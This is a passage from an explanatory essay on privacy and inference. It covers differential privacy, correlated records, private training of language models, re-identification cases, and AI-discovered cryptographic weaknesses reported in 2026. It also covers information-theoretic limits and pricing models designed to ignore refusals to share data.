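| 5 | 148 | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

Warner's respondents randomize their answers before anyone else sees them. More often, a trusted organization, called a *curator*, collects true answers and adds noise to the results it publishes. One person can change a count of people with diabetes by at most one, so the curator can protect everyone by adding a random number with an average size of 1/ε. At an ε of 1.1, the published count for the 1,000 applicants would be off by about one person on average, compared with about 22 for an estimate from the spinner.

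The extra accuracy requires giving the curator every true answer. If the insurer is the curator, the noise protects applicants from people who read its statistics, but not from the insurer itself.

### Why a better inferrer gets no further

Differential privacy's protection doesn't weaken when a different model reads the output, as the protection of rewritten posts did. Suppose a future system reads a published count and concludes that Ana has diabetes, and let T be the set of counts that would lead it to this conclusion. Changing Ana's record changes the probability that the count falls in T, and therefore the probability of the conclusion, by a factor of at most e^ε. A more powerful system might have a different T, but the same limit applies to every set of outputs. Dwork and Roth write that an analyst can't weaken the protection "simply by sitting in a corner and thinking about the output".

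Side information doesn't change the limit either. An insurer with Ana's pharmacy records might start from a prior of 50% instead of 10%. A "yes" from the spinner would then raise its estimate to 75%, but the likelihood ratio would still be 3. If the insurer was already 99% sure, differential privacy couldn't make it less sure.

Exact statistics offer no such protection, even when they cover large groups. In an example from Dwork and Roth, someone asks a medical database how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X have it. Subtracting one answer from the other reveals whether X has the trait. A curator could refuse to answer the second question, but the refusal might itself reveal something. Adding enough noise to both answers avoids the problem, because the difference between them is then mostly noise.

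A method needs randomness to offer this guarantee and still be useful. A useful method must give different results for some pair of databases. Turning one of those databases into the other, one record at a time, must change the result at some step. An inferrer who knew all the other records at that step could work out the remaining one from the result.

### How repeated releases weaken it

Epsilons add up over repeated answers. If the insurer asks about diabetes every year and applicants spin again each time, two answers of "yes" multiply the odds by 9 and raise a 10% prior to 50%. Five raise it to 96%. Applicants can avoid this by spinning once and repeating the same answer every year, so that the insurer learns nothing new.

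A curator who publishes many statistics has to divide a limited total epsilon among them. With a total epsilon of 1, the curator can publish one count with an average error of one person, or ten counts with an average error of ten people each. Under what Dwork and Roth call the "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery", overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever method is used to protect the data.

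Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, calls the choice of epsilon a social question, complicated by privacy losses that accumulate over a lifetime and across databases. A hospital can track what it has published about its patients, but it can't control what their insurers, employers and phone companies publish.

### What it means for someone deciding whether to take part

The limit on likelihood ratios also limits the consequences of joining a study. Suppose someone has a 2% chance of losing their insurance if they stay out of a health study. If the study publishes its results with an epsilon of 0.1, joining can raise that chance to at most 2.2%. With an epsilon of 2, the limit is nearly 15%. Dwork and Roth show that the same factor limits the change in a person's expected well-being, however they value the possible outcomes.

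The limit also applies to leaving data out, so staying out can't reduce a person's risk by much. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy* (2006), writes that a person has only a "nominal gain" from concealing or misrepresenting their data. A small epsilon removes most of the reason to refuse, because the published results would reveal nearly as much about a person without their data.

This guarantee covers only what the study publishes. An insurer that runs the study and keeps a list of people who declined can still hold their refusal against them, as it could with the fitness app.

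### Why no useful release can prevent all learning

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter goal, that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork proved in the 2006 paper that no useful database can meet this goal. Suppose a database reveals the average height of women of different nationalities, and someone already knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They can now work out Gross's exact height, even if her own record isn't in the database.

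The general proof turns the useful part of a release into an encryption key:

1. A useful release tells its readers something they couldn't have predicted, such as the exact digits of several averages.
2. Someone who knows those digits in advance uses them to scramble a secret about a person, and gives the scrambled message to an inferrer.
3. The message is meaningless by itself, but the inferrer can decode it after reading the release.

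Any useful release could therefore breach somebody's privacy if combined with some particular piece of side information. The proof is rather contrived, since whoever scrambles the secret must already know it. But even without such a trick, ordinary research can affect people who took no part in it.

Dwork's 2011 paper describes a smoker called Mary, whose insurance premium rises after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The premium would have risen whether or not she took part, because one person hardly affects the result of a large study. It might not have risen if the insurer hadn't known that she smoked. In Dwork's words, Mary is "harmed by the finding", though the finding also helps her by persuading her to join a program to stop smoking.

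### Is this a violation of Mary's privacy?

*Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* (Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, 2016) argued that differential privacy can fail to protect people whose records are connected. McSherry replied in the comments that differential privacy conceals the data that comes from each person, not all data about that person. If others would learn a fact about someone with or without that person's data, the person can no longer keep it secret. McSherry added that whether learning such a fact counts as a loss of privacy is "probably a lot more debatable" than what differential privacy guarantees.

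Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) take a firmer position in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They argue that researchers can't have violated the privacy of a 40-year-old smoker today by linking smoking to cancer, because they established the link before that smoker was born. Calling this a violation, they write, would "define science to be a privacy attack". They also point out that a prediction about the smoker's cancer risk doesn't belong to the smoker in the way a medical record does, because it changes if the input changes from "smoker" to "non-smoker".

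Others put more weight on what happens to the person. The sociologists Karen Levy and danah boyd argued that laws built around individuals can't deal with harms that arise through connections between people. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) start from that argument in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*. Making the survey about family plans differentially private would hardly help the job applicants in Kasy's example.

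Everyone in this dispute agrees about what happens to Mary and disagrees only about what to call it. Bun and colleagues have a strong point about research, since a rule against learning that smoking causes cancer would have kept Mary from a warning that might save her life. But even if a finding isn't about Mary, it doesn't follow that an insurer should be free to charge her more because of it. Their distinction between facts about populations and facts about people also becomes harder to apply as the population gets smaller, because a finding about a family of ten is nearly a finding about each member.

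### When relatives' records are alike

Suppose Ben lives with nine relatives, and an infection would spread to all ten of them or to none. The chance that they are all infected is 10%. A health agency publishes the number of infected people at each address, with noise at an epsilon of 0.5, so the published number is off by two people on average. If the published number is ten or more, that result is e^(10 × 0.5), or about 148, times as likely if the whole family is infected as if nobody is. The probability that Ben is infected then rises from 10% to 94%.

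The table shows the highest probability that the published number could support for households of different sizes.

| People in the household, including Ben | If the agency counts Ben | If Ben refuses to be counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |
| 4 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 94% | 91% |

In the household of ten, Ben's refusal makes almost no difference. Releasing the number this way satisfies differential privacy, but anyone who reads it can still be nearly certain that Ben is infected.

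Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala showed in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that this problem has no general solution. A method that assumed nothing about how people's records are connected would have to protect Ben even if either everyone in his town was infected or nobody was. Every possible result would then have to be about as likely in a town where nobody was infected as in one where everybody was. This would protect Ben, but the results would be so inaccurate that we could learn almost nothing about the town from them.

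Kifer and Machanavajjhala then developed a framework called Pufferfish, which makes the assumptions explicit. Its user lists the secrets to protect, such as whether Ben is infected, and a set of *data distributions*, which are possible accounts of how the records came about. *IHP “Nexus” Workshop on Privacy and Security* (2016), a blog post about a research meeting, explains that the guarantee has to hold for every pair of secrets and every distribution in the set. For Ben, this means that

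P(result, if Ben is infected) ≤ e^ε × P(result, if Ben is not infected)

under each distribution on the list.

The loss of accuracy depends on that list. If it contains only distributions in which people's infections are unrelated, an average error of two people is enough for an epsilon of 0.5. If it includes a distribution in which households of ten are infected together, the average error has to be about 20. An error of that size would make the figure for one household useless but would hardly matter in a national count of a million cases. If the list includes a distribution in which a whole town of 10,000 is infected together, the average error rises to 20,000, more than the town's population. Pufferfish also gives up some of the protection against side information, because an inferrer might know of a connection that nobody put on the list.

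Ghosh and Kleinberg ask how much protection ordinary differential privacy gives when records are connected. They use *inferential privacy*, which limits how far a result can change the odds of a fact about someone:

posterior odds ≤ e^ν × prior odds

If everyone's records are independent, ν equals ε. It can be 2ε for identical twins and nε for n people with identical records, which is why the likelihood ratio for the household of ten was 148.

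For weaker connections, they measure each person's *influence* on another. This is half the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which changing one record can alter the probability of the other's value, with all remaining records fixed. If the influences on each person add up to no more than 1 − s, then

ν ≤ 2ε/s

If each of three siblings' records can change the probability of anything in another sibling's record by a factor of at most 1.65, each sibling's influence on another is at most 0.25. The two influences on any one sibling add up to at most 0.5, so s is 0.5 and ν is at most 4ε. To keep ν at or below 0.5, a curator can set ε to 0.125, which raises the average error of a count from two people to eight.

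The loss of accuracy grows as s shrinks. When the total influence approaches 1, the protection can become many times weaker than one would expect from epsilon. Ghosh and Kleinberg show that a small change in the strength of the connections can sometimes cause a sudden, large change in what an inferrer learns. When records tend to rise and fall together, adding noise to a total, a standard method, reveals as much as any method with the same epsilon could.

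Liu and colleagues tested the problem on records from Gowalla, a service on which people shared their locations with friends. They inferred users' locations by combining differentially private results with information about who the users' friends were. Their remedy adds more noise when records depend more strongly on each other. It assumes the curator knows exactly how strong that dependence is. Overestimating it makes the results less accurate than necessary, while underestimating it leaves people less protected than they were told.

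McSherry objected to the statement by Liu and colleagues that differential privacy assumes independent records. The household example supports the objection, because the promise about Ben's own participation held even though his relatives' records matched his. McSherry also asked about how the group measured leakage, and Liu replied that an attacker who knew how records were related would learn something even at an epsilon of zero. But at zero the published result contains no information about the data, so some of the measured leakage must have come from what the attacker already knew.

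Stronger protection also involves a conflict between relatives. Mittal gave the example of someone who stays out of a genetic database that includes a close relative. McSherry questioned whether people have the right to suppress a relative's contribution in order to keep their own genomes secret.

### Training a model and using it

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one record in its training data, but not what the trained model can infer from information someone later gives it. A differentially private model of cancer risk would barely change if Mary's record were removed from its training data, but its prediction for her could change a lot if her input changed from "smoker" to "non-smoker".

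An argument about the US census depended on this distinction. Kenny and colleagues used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private data as with the ordinary 2010 data. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new data might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues answered that differential privacy had worked as intended, because it protects each person's census answers while letting researchers learn general patterns. Leaving the ethnicity question blank on the census form would still have given a voter almost no protection against this kind of prediction.

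Developers of language models can build the protection into training. The usual method has four steps, which they repeat many times:

1. Calculate how each training example would change the model.
2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size.
3. Add the changes together.
4. Add random noise to the total, and update the model.

The second step limits the effect of each example, and the noise hides what remains.

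Google used this method for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model it released in 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 0.00000000011. Delta is a small amount added to the right-hand side of the definition to allow for rare outputs that break the epsilon limit. It needs to be tiny because, as Dwork and Roth warn, a curator could publish a few people's complete records and still satisfy the definition if delta were around one divided by the number of records.

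VaultGemma's epsilon applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not to a person. Someone whose illness is described in five sequences could have a combined epsilon of 10. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate. Seven copies of one sequence would have a combined epsilon of 14, which allows a likelihood ratio of more than a million.

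These are worst-case limits, and tests of the model found much less leakage. The researchers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model they compared had produced some. This test measures copying, so it might not detect a fact that the model had learned and reworded.

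Private training made the model less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so private training may not account for the whole difference. Sinha and colleagues say private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

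An epsilon of 2 is strict by the standards of earlier systems. *Differentially Private Language Models for Secure Data Sharing* (2022) describes text-classification models that performed well only at an epsilon of 100 or more, although later methods performed well at lower values. The US Census Bureau chose a total epsilon of 19.61 for the 2020 census data that states use to draw voting districts. That allows a likelihood ratio of more than 300 million, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. But a large epsilon doesn't prove that a system leaks. Dwork and Roth explain that the actual loss could be anything from a meaningless breach to the exposure of the whole database. Systems are also hard to compare when one epsilon covers a sequence of text and another covers a person.

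Some developers apply differential privacy only when they *fine-tune* a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorized personal information from its original training data. A company could truthfully say it had fine-tuned its chatbot on customers' messages with differential privacy, and the chatbot could still repeat a phone number from an old web page.

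A model trained entirely with differential privacy could still infer that someone who complains about a hook turn probably lives in Melbourne. Many documents link hook turns to Melbourne, so the model can learn the link without depending much on any one of them. VaultGemma may be worse at such inferences than other models because it has learned fewer facts, but differential privacy doesn't guarantee this, and better training methods could close the gap.

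To limit what a model infers from their own information, people would have to randomize it before the model received it, as Warner's respondents did. An applicant could use the spinner for each health question on an insurer's form. Adding more noise would make the model's predictions about them less accurate, which would help someone hide an illness from an insurer but hinder someone who wanted a doctor to diagnose it.

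## Which other protections weaken as inference improves, and which do not?

An applicant who uses Warner's spinner to randomize an answer gets the same protection however good the insurer's software becomes. Most other protections depend on the inferrer's limits. Removing names from records works only if nobody has the outside facts and the patience to put them back. Encryption works as long as nobody can solve the mathematical problem it relies on. A few measures, such as never recording a fact, work against any inferrer.

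### Removing names and blurring details

In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers hospital records that omitted patients' names but included each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. The list had the same three facts next to each voter's name. Six people on it shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his medical record.

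Sweeney later estimated from 1990 census data that these three facts probably single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation with 2000 census data and got 63%. Daniel Barth-Jones argued that the Weld match was less certain than it looked, because many Cambridge residents weren't on the voter list and one of them could have shared his details. Newspapers had also reported Weld's collapse at a public event, which made his record easier to confirm.

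In 1998, Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney proposed a rule called *k-anonymity*. The publisher lists the traits an outsider might know, called *quasi-identifiers*, and makes them less specific until each combination in the table belongs to at least k people. The table below is 3-anonymous for age and ZIP code.

| Age | ZIP code | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 021xx | Diabetes |
| 30–39 | 021xx | Asthma |
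| 30–39 | 021xx | Migraine |
| 40–49 | 021xx | Diabetes |
| 40–49 | 021xx | Diabetes |
| 40–49 | 021xx | Diabetes |

A neighbor who knows that Carl is 45 and went to this hospital learns that he has diabetes, because everyone in his group has it. Ana, who is 34, could have asthma, migraines or diabetes. But a colleague who knows that she doesn't have asthma or migraines can tell that she has diabetes. Anyone who finds a second hospital's 3-anonymous table, in which Ana's group has diabetes, gout and an ulcer, can tell too, because diabetes is the only condition that appears in both of her groups.

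Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues described the first two problems in 2006 and proposed a stricter rule, *l-diversity*, which requires each group to contain at least l well-represented conditions. That would protect Carl from his neighbor. An inferrer could still learn someone's condition by ruling out the other l − 1, so the publisher has to guess how much outsiders know.

A publisher using k-anonymity has to guess which traits an attacker already knows. In 2022, Aloni Cohen used LinkedIn to identify three students in a k-anonymized dataset from the online course provider edX, and showed that thousands more might be vulnerable. The provider had followed the method and relied on it to comply with a student privacy law.

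Some datasets have no short list of quasi-identifiers. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings from some 480,000 subscribers, with numbers in place of names. Narayanan and Shmatikov calculated that eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of which could be wrong, would single out that subscriber's record in 99% of cases if the dates were accurate to within two weeks. To look for real people, they compared only a few dozen users of the film site IMDb with the Netflix data, and found two strong matches.

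Traits that reveal little on their own, such as a taste in films, can identify a person when combined. Thirty yes-or-no traits give about a billion combinations, enough to single out nearly everyone in a city of a million if the traits are unrelated and evenly split. Language models can now extract such traits from ordinary prose, so almost anything a person has written could serve as a quasi-identifier.

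Publishing only totals and averages is safer, but detailed tables can still reveal information about individuals. If three people live on a block, the youngest is 8, the median age is 36 and the average is 30, the third resident must be 46. The US Census Bureau tried this on its own 2010 tables with software that solved millions of such problems together. By the bureau's count, the reconstructed records exactly matched the real ones for 46% of the population, and using commercial data, it correctly attached names to 17%. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that chance alone would produce many of the matches. The experiment still helped persuade the bureau to adopt differential privacy.

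### Why encryption is different

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Trying every key of a common length would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, trying them all would still cost as much as about 2¹¹⁸ attempts do today, which no attacker could afford. The same price cut would reduce the cost of a $70 investigation by Paleka and colleagues' agent to seven cents.

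A mathematical discovery can break encryption that cheaper computing can't. Two computers that have never been in contact use *public-key cryptography* to agree on a key over a line that others may be watching. RSA, one of the oldest such systems, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve systems depend on a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so standards bodies have been introducing *post-quantum* systems based on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

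Two related tools let people use data without showing it. *Secure multi-party computation* lets several people calculate a joint result while keeping their inputs private. To find their average salary, three colleagues could each split their salary into three random numbers that add up to it, keep one and give one to each of the others. Each then announces the sum of the three numbers they hold. These sums add up to their combined salaries, which they divide by three. This version relies on private channels and a limit on collusion, but general methods for two people also rely on some mathematical problem being hard to solve. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, it can show that someone is over 18 without revealing their birth date.

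Both tools hide the inputs but reveal the result. If only two colleagues compute their average salary, each can work out what the other earns. Zero-knowledge proofs can lead to unraveling, just as selective disclosure can.

### What AI found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) describes two attacks developed by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One targets HAWK, a post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for standardization by NIST, the US standards institute. The model found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

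A 96-core server could then recover a HAWK-256 key in three hours and 42 minutes, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). But HAWK-256 is a small version meant as a target for researchers. The versions intended for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, remain impractical to attack (The Hacker News, 2026). *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that no deployed system used HAWK and that its designers withdrew it from the NIST process.

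The other attack was on AES-128, a version of the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once both sides have a key. The full cipher scrambles data in ten rounds and is unbroken, but the attack works on a version with only seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack, but completely impractical because it needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.

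On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie the main post-quantum standards. One paper gives a faster quantum algorithm for problems like those behind ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on keys, and ML-DSA, which they use for signatures. The number of steps in the attack grows *quasi-polynomially* with a size n, or roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ if it grows as n^(log₂ n), compared with 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² if it grows as 2ⁿ.

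The constants matter a great deal. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of outside cryptographers, estimates that even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break this way. Attacks that need far fewer operations were already known, and those are out of reach too. The two standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks of that size, so the speedup doesn't directly apply to their stronger versions. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none of any kind on mainstream systems that use lattices without the special structure.

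Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, was more pessimistic about the theory, writing that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", but agreed that the algorithm seemed impractical. How much it can be improved is still unknown. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, since a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer resources.

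Separate findings affect cryptography that people use now. On December 2, the White House cyber office (ONCD), NSA, and CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but assessed that there was no immediate and widespread threat. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so fixing a programming error won't remove them.

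The two companies say that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They haven't named the algorithms or published their methods. But they now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. NIST (2026) has also urged organizations to speed up the change, starting with high-risk systems.

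Outsiders suspect that elliptic curves are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues, including security writer Bruce Schneier's report that a reliable source had called P-256, a widely used curve, broken. Cryptographers call a system broken when any attack takes less computation than expected, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the findings, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. None of this is confirmed, but it makes some recent reassurance out of date. On December 1, Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* said that people's messages and banking apps were as secure as before, because most services relied on RSA or elliptic curves and not on the new standards.

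### Messages recorded today

Someone who records an encrypted conversation can keep it until they are able to read it. If the two computers agreed on their key with elliptic curves, the recording includes that exchange, and a later attack on it would decrypt the rest of the conversation. Better encryption protects only what people send after they adopt it. The NSA warned, in a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to read later.

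The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years until better encryption is in place, and z the number of years until someone can break the old kind. Some data will be exposed too early if

x + y > z

If a clinic takes two years to replace its system and an attack is ten years away, a delivery address that matters for a month is safe, but a diagnosis that a patient wants to keep private for 40 years is not.

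Flaws in signatures are less dangerous in this respect, because a forger can't go back and read old messages. Companies have therefore hurried more to replace their methods for agreeing on keys, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. About 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. An attacker has to break both methods to read traffic that combines them. Traffic recorded before the change is protected only by the older method.

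The danger also depends on who recorded the traffic. An intelligence agency may have stored years of it, but an insurer that wants to know whether an applicant has diabetes almost certainly hasn't.

### What encryption leaves visible

Even perfect encryption usually leaves metadata exposed, such as who contacted whom, when, and how much they sent. Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler at Stanford studied volunteers' phone records without hearing any calls. One volunteer had talked at length with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy, and phoned a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers confirmed from public sources that the volunteer had a heart condition.

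Better inference makes metadata more revealing. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that guesses the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the sizes and timing of its data packets. Several providers responded by adding random padding, which hides the packet sizes without changing the encryption.

Encryption also does not limit what the intended recipient can infer. An insurer that receives an encrypted form decrypts it and can then draw any inference the answers support.

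### Facts that no inferrer can recover

One kind of encryption doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve. Suppose Ana wants to send her doctor one bit, 1 if she has diabetes and 0 if she doesn't. They have already flipped a coin together in secret. If it came up heads, she sends the bit as it is, and if it came up tails, she sends the opposite. If an eavesdropper sees a 1, that 1 was equally likely whether or not Ana has diabetes, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

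This is the *one-time pad*. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that it keeps a message secret even from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, so none of the discoveries of 2026 could affect it. It is rarely practical, because the two sides need a secret coin flip for every bit they send and can never reuse one. If Ana used the same flip for two answers, anyone could tell whether the answers were the same. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read parts of thousands of their messages.

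Not creating data is a simpler protection. In 2016, a US grand jury demanded records about users of the messaging service Signal. For the one requested account that existed, the company could supply only when the user had registered and the date of the last connection. It kept nothing else, so later models will not be able to infer more from that reply.

Deleting data protects a person as well as withholding it only if the deletion covers every copy and everything made from the data. Everalbum, the maker of the photo app Ever, promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. It also used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to delete the pictures and the models it had built with them. A person who deletes an account normally can't check whether the company has deleted their data or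 what it made from the data. An insurer that has estimated someone's risk from a record may keep the estimate after it deletes the record.

Neither method protects the attribute itself, which other people's data or another of the person's own traces may still reveal.

### A ceiling on what analysis can extract

A better model can make better use of data, but it can't find information that isn't there. The *data-processing inequality* makes this exact. Let A be an attribute, X the data an inferrer holds and Z any result it computes from X. The *mutual information* I(A; X) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about A:

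I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A | X)

Here H(A) is the entropy of A, and H(A | X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. If Z depends on A only through X, then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

The proof takes a few lines. There are two ways to add up what X and Z together reveal about A:

I(A; X) + I(A; Z | X) = I(A; Z) + I(A; X | Z)

Someone who already has X learns nothing more about A from Z, so the second term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(A; Z) can't exceed I(A; X).

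In the earlier diabetes example, 10% of applicants had diabetes, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Suppose an insurer knows only whether each applicant answered the question. A quarter of the silent applicants and about 5% of those who answered have diabetes, so knowing whether someone answered provides about 0.05 bits of information about whether they have diabetes. No model can get more than that from it on average. This limit assumes perfect knowledge of how silence and diabetes are related, so further training can only bring a model closer to it. But the limit applies only if X includes everything the system holds about the person, including anything it memorized in training.

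The inequality does not guarantee that recorded messages will stay secret. If a message was encrypted with RSA or elliptic curves, the recording and the public key together usually contain everything needed to work out the content, and only the amount of calculation required prevents it. A one-time pad avoids this problem because the mutual information between the message and its encrypted form is zero.

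Researchers can rarely calculate the ceiling for real lives, but they can see how close to it many different methods seem to get. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families at age 15. They had 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected from birth to age nine. The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen:

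R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1. The best score was about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for everyone. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. The teams also tended to make similar mistakes about the same families, which suggests that the data limited them more than their methods did.

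Later work partly confirms this. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and, in 2024, traced the errors to several sources. Some important events happened after the period the data covered, some facts were never in the survey, and 4,242 families were too few for a model to learn complicated patterns. More data could help with the last two.

A 2023 Danish study by Germans Savcisens and colleagues shows what richer records can add. It described life2vec, a model trained on official records of about six million people's health, jobs and incomes. In a test group of people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within four years, the model correctly predicted who had died and who had survived 78% of the time, better than the earlier methods the researchers tried. That accuracy is less impressive for a whole population, where far fewer people die. If 3% of people died in that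 period and the model was right about 78% of both groups, only about one in ten of the people it predicted would die would actually have died.

These studies are about predicting future events, which depend partly on things that haven't happened yet. A person's diabetes or home town is already a fact, and most people leave traces of such facts. Poor predictions of eviction therefore don't show that a withheld diagnosis is safe from inference.

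The ceiling also applies only to a fixed set of data. If an inferrer adds further data Y, the limit becomes

I(A; X, Y) = I(A; X) + I(A; Y | X)

The added term is never negative, and it can be large even when Y reveals nothing alone. In the one-time pad, neither the encrypted bit nor the coin flip alone carries any information about Ana's diabetes, but anyone who has both can tell whether she has it. An insurer that puts a silent applicant's chance of diabetes at 25% can't raise or lower that figure by running a better model on the same blank form. If it links the form to pharmacy records that show regular purchases of insulin, it can raise the figure using an ordinary spreadsheet.

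## Can decision-makers be made to ignore what a refusal suggests?

An insurer that can infer something from a blank answer doesn't have to act on it. Its engineers can build a pricing model that ignores who refused, and lawmakers can forbid it to charge people more for refusing. Neither approach makes the withheld information harder to infer.

### A model that doesn't count the refusal

Leemann and colleagues designed such a model for the insurer with the optional fitness app. They call the standard it meets *Protected User Consent*. Let b be a customer's base features, such as age and state, and z the fitness data that sharers provide. With the most common way of measuring errors, the rule is:

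quote for a non-sharer = average cost of everyone with the same b

quote for a sharer = average cost of sharers with the same b and the same z

"Everyone" includes people who share their data. An ordinary model would assign a non-sharer the average cost of other non-sharers alone with the same b, which is higher if people who decline the app tend to be less fit.

The insurer can't achieve this just by deleting the column that records who shared, because an empty fitness score also reveals who didn't. Leemann and colleagues therefore require the model's average error for non-sharers to be at least as large as that of the best model that uses only b and treats all customers alike. A model that did better would have to be using something else about non-sharers as a group. Leemann and colleagues prove that no model meeting this requirement predicts better than the rule above, and that the rule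 predicts at least as well overall as a model without any fitness data.

To train such a model, the insurer adds a copy of each sharer's record with the fitness score removed. The table shows the paper's example of three customers in New South Wales with the same basic plan.

| Record | Fitness score | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| First sharer | 87% | $3,000 |
| Copy of first sharer | blank | $3,000 |
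| Second sharer | 92% | $5,000 |
| Copy of second sharer | blank | $5,000 |
| Non-sharer | blank | $64,000 |

A model trained on the three original records would learn that a blank score means a cost of $64,000. With the copies added, the average cost for a blank is $24,000, the same as the average for the three customers. The method works with many kinds of model. If there are several optional questions, it removes answers at random so that the model is trained on many combinations of blanks.

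Leemann and colleagues tested ordinary models on eight public datasets. The penalty of almost 20% came from predicting people's incomes when their working hours were optional, where the average prediction for non-sharers was 18.8% lower than their base features justified. On a set of insurance claims, the penalty was only 5.2%. Adding the copies reduced these penalties to 1.2% and 0.1%. But in six of the eight datasets, including these two, the researchers had deleted values themselves, with a probability that depended on the value, and nobody had actually refused to share anything. The results show that refusals affect models' predictions, but not how large a penalty real customers face.

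The protection also makes the company's predictions somewhat less accurate. In one test, a model predicted whether people would reoffend, and people shared their number of prior offenses only if it helped them. The error rate was 42.9% without that number, 40.9% with it under Protected User Consent, and 36.7% for an ordinary model.

### Models that leave nothing to gain by withholding

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) starts from the opposite worry, that people will hide bad news to get a better decision. Many American college applicants take both the SAT and the ACT and may report only the better score. The college can't tell applicants who left out a score from those who took only one test.

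Suppose every score is either high or low. The college wants to accept an applicant with a high ACT score who never took the SAT, but reject one with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It can't do both, because the applicant with the low SAT score would leave it out. In the researchers' example, the rule that makes the fewest errors rejects everyone who reports only an ACT score, including applicants who never took the SAT.

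All of their models satisfy one condition. Let f be 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, let x be everything a person could report, and let x′ be the same report with some answers left out. Then

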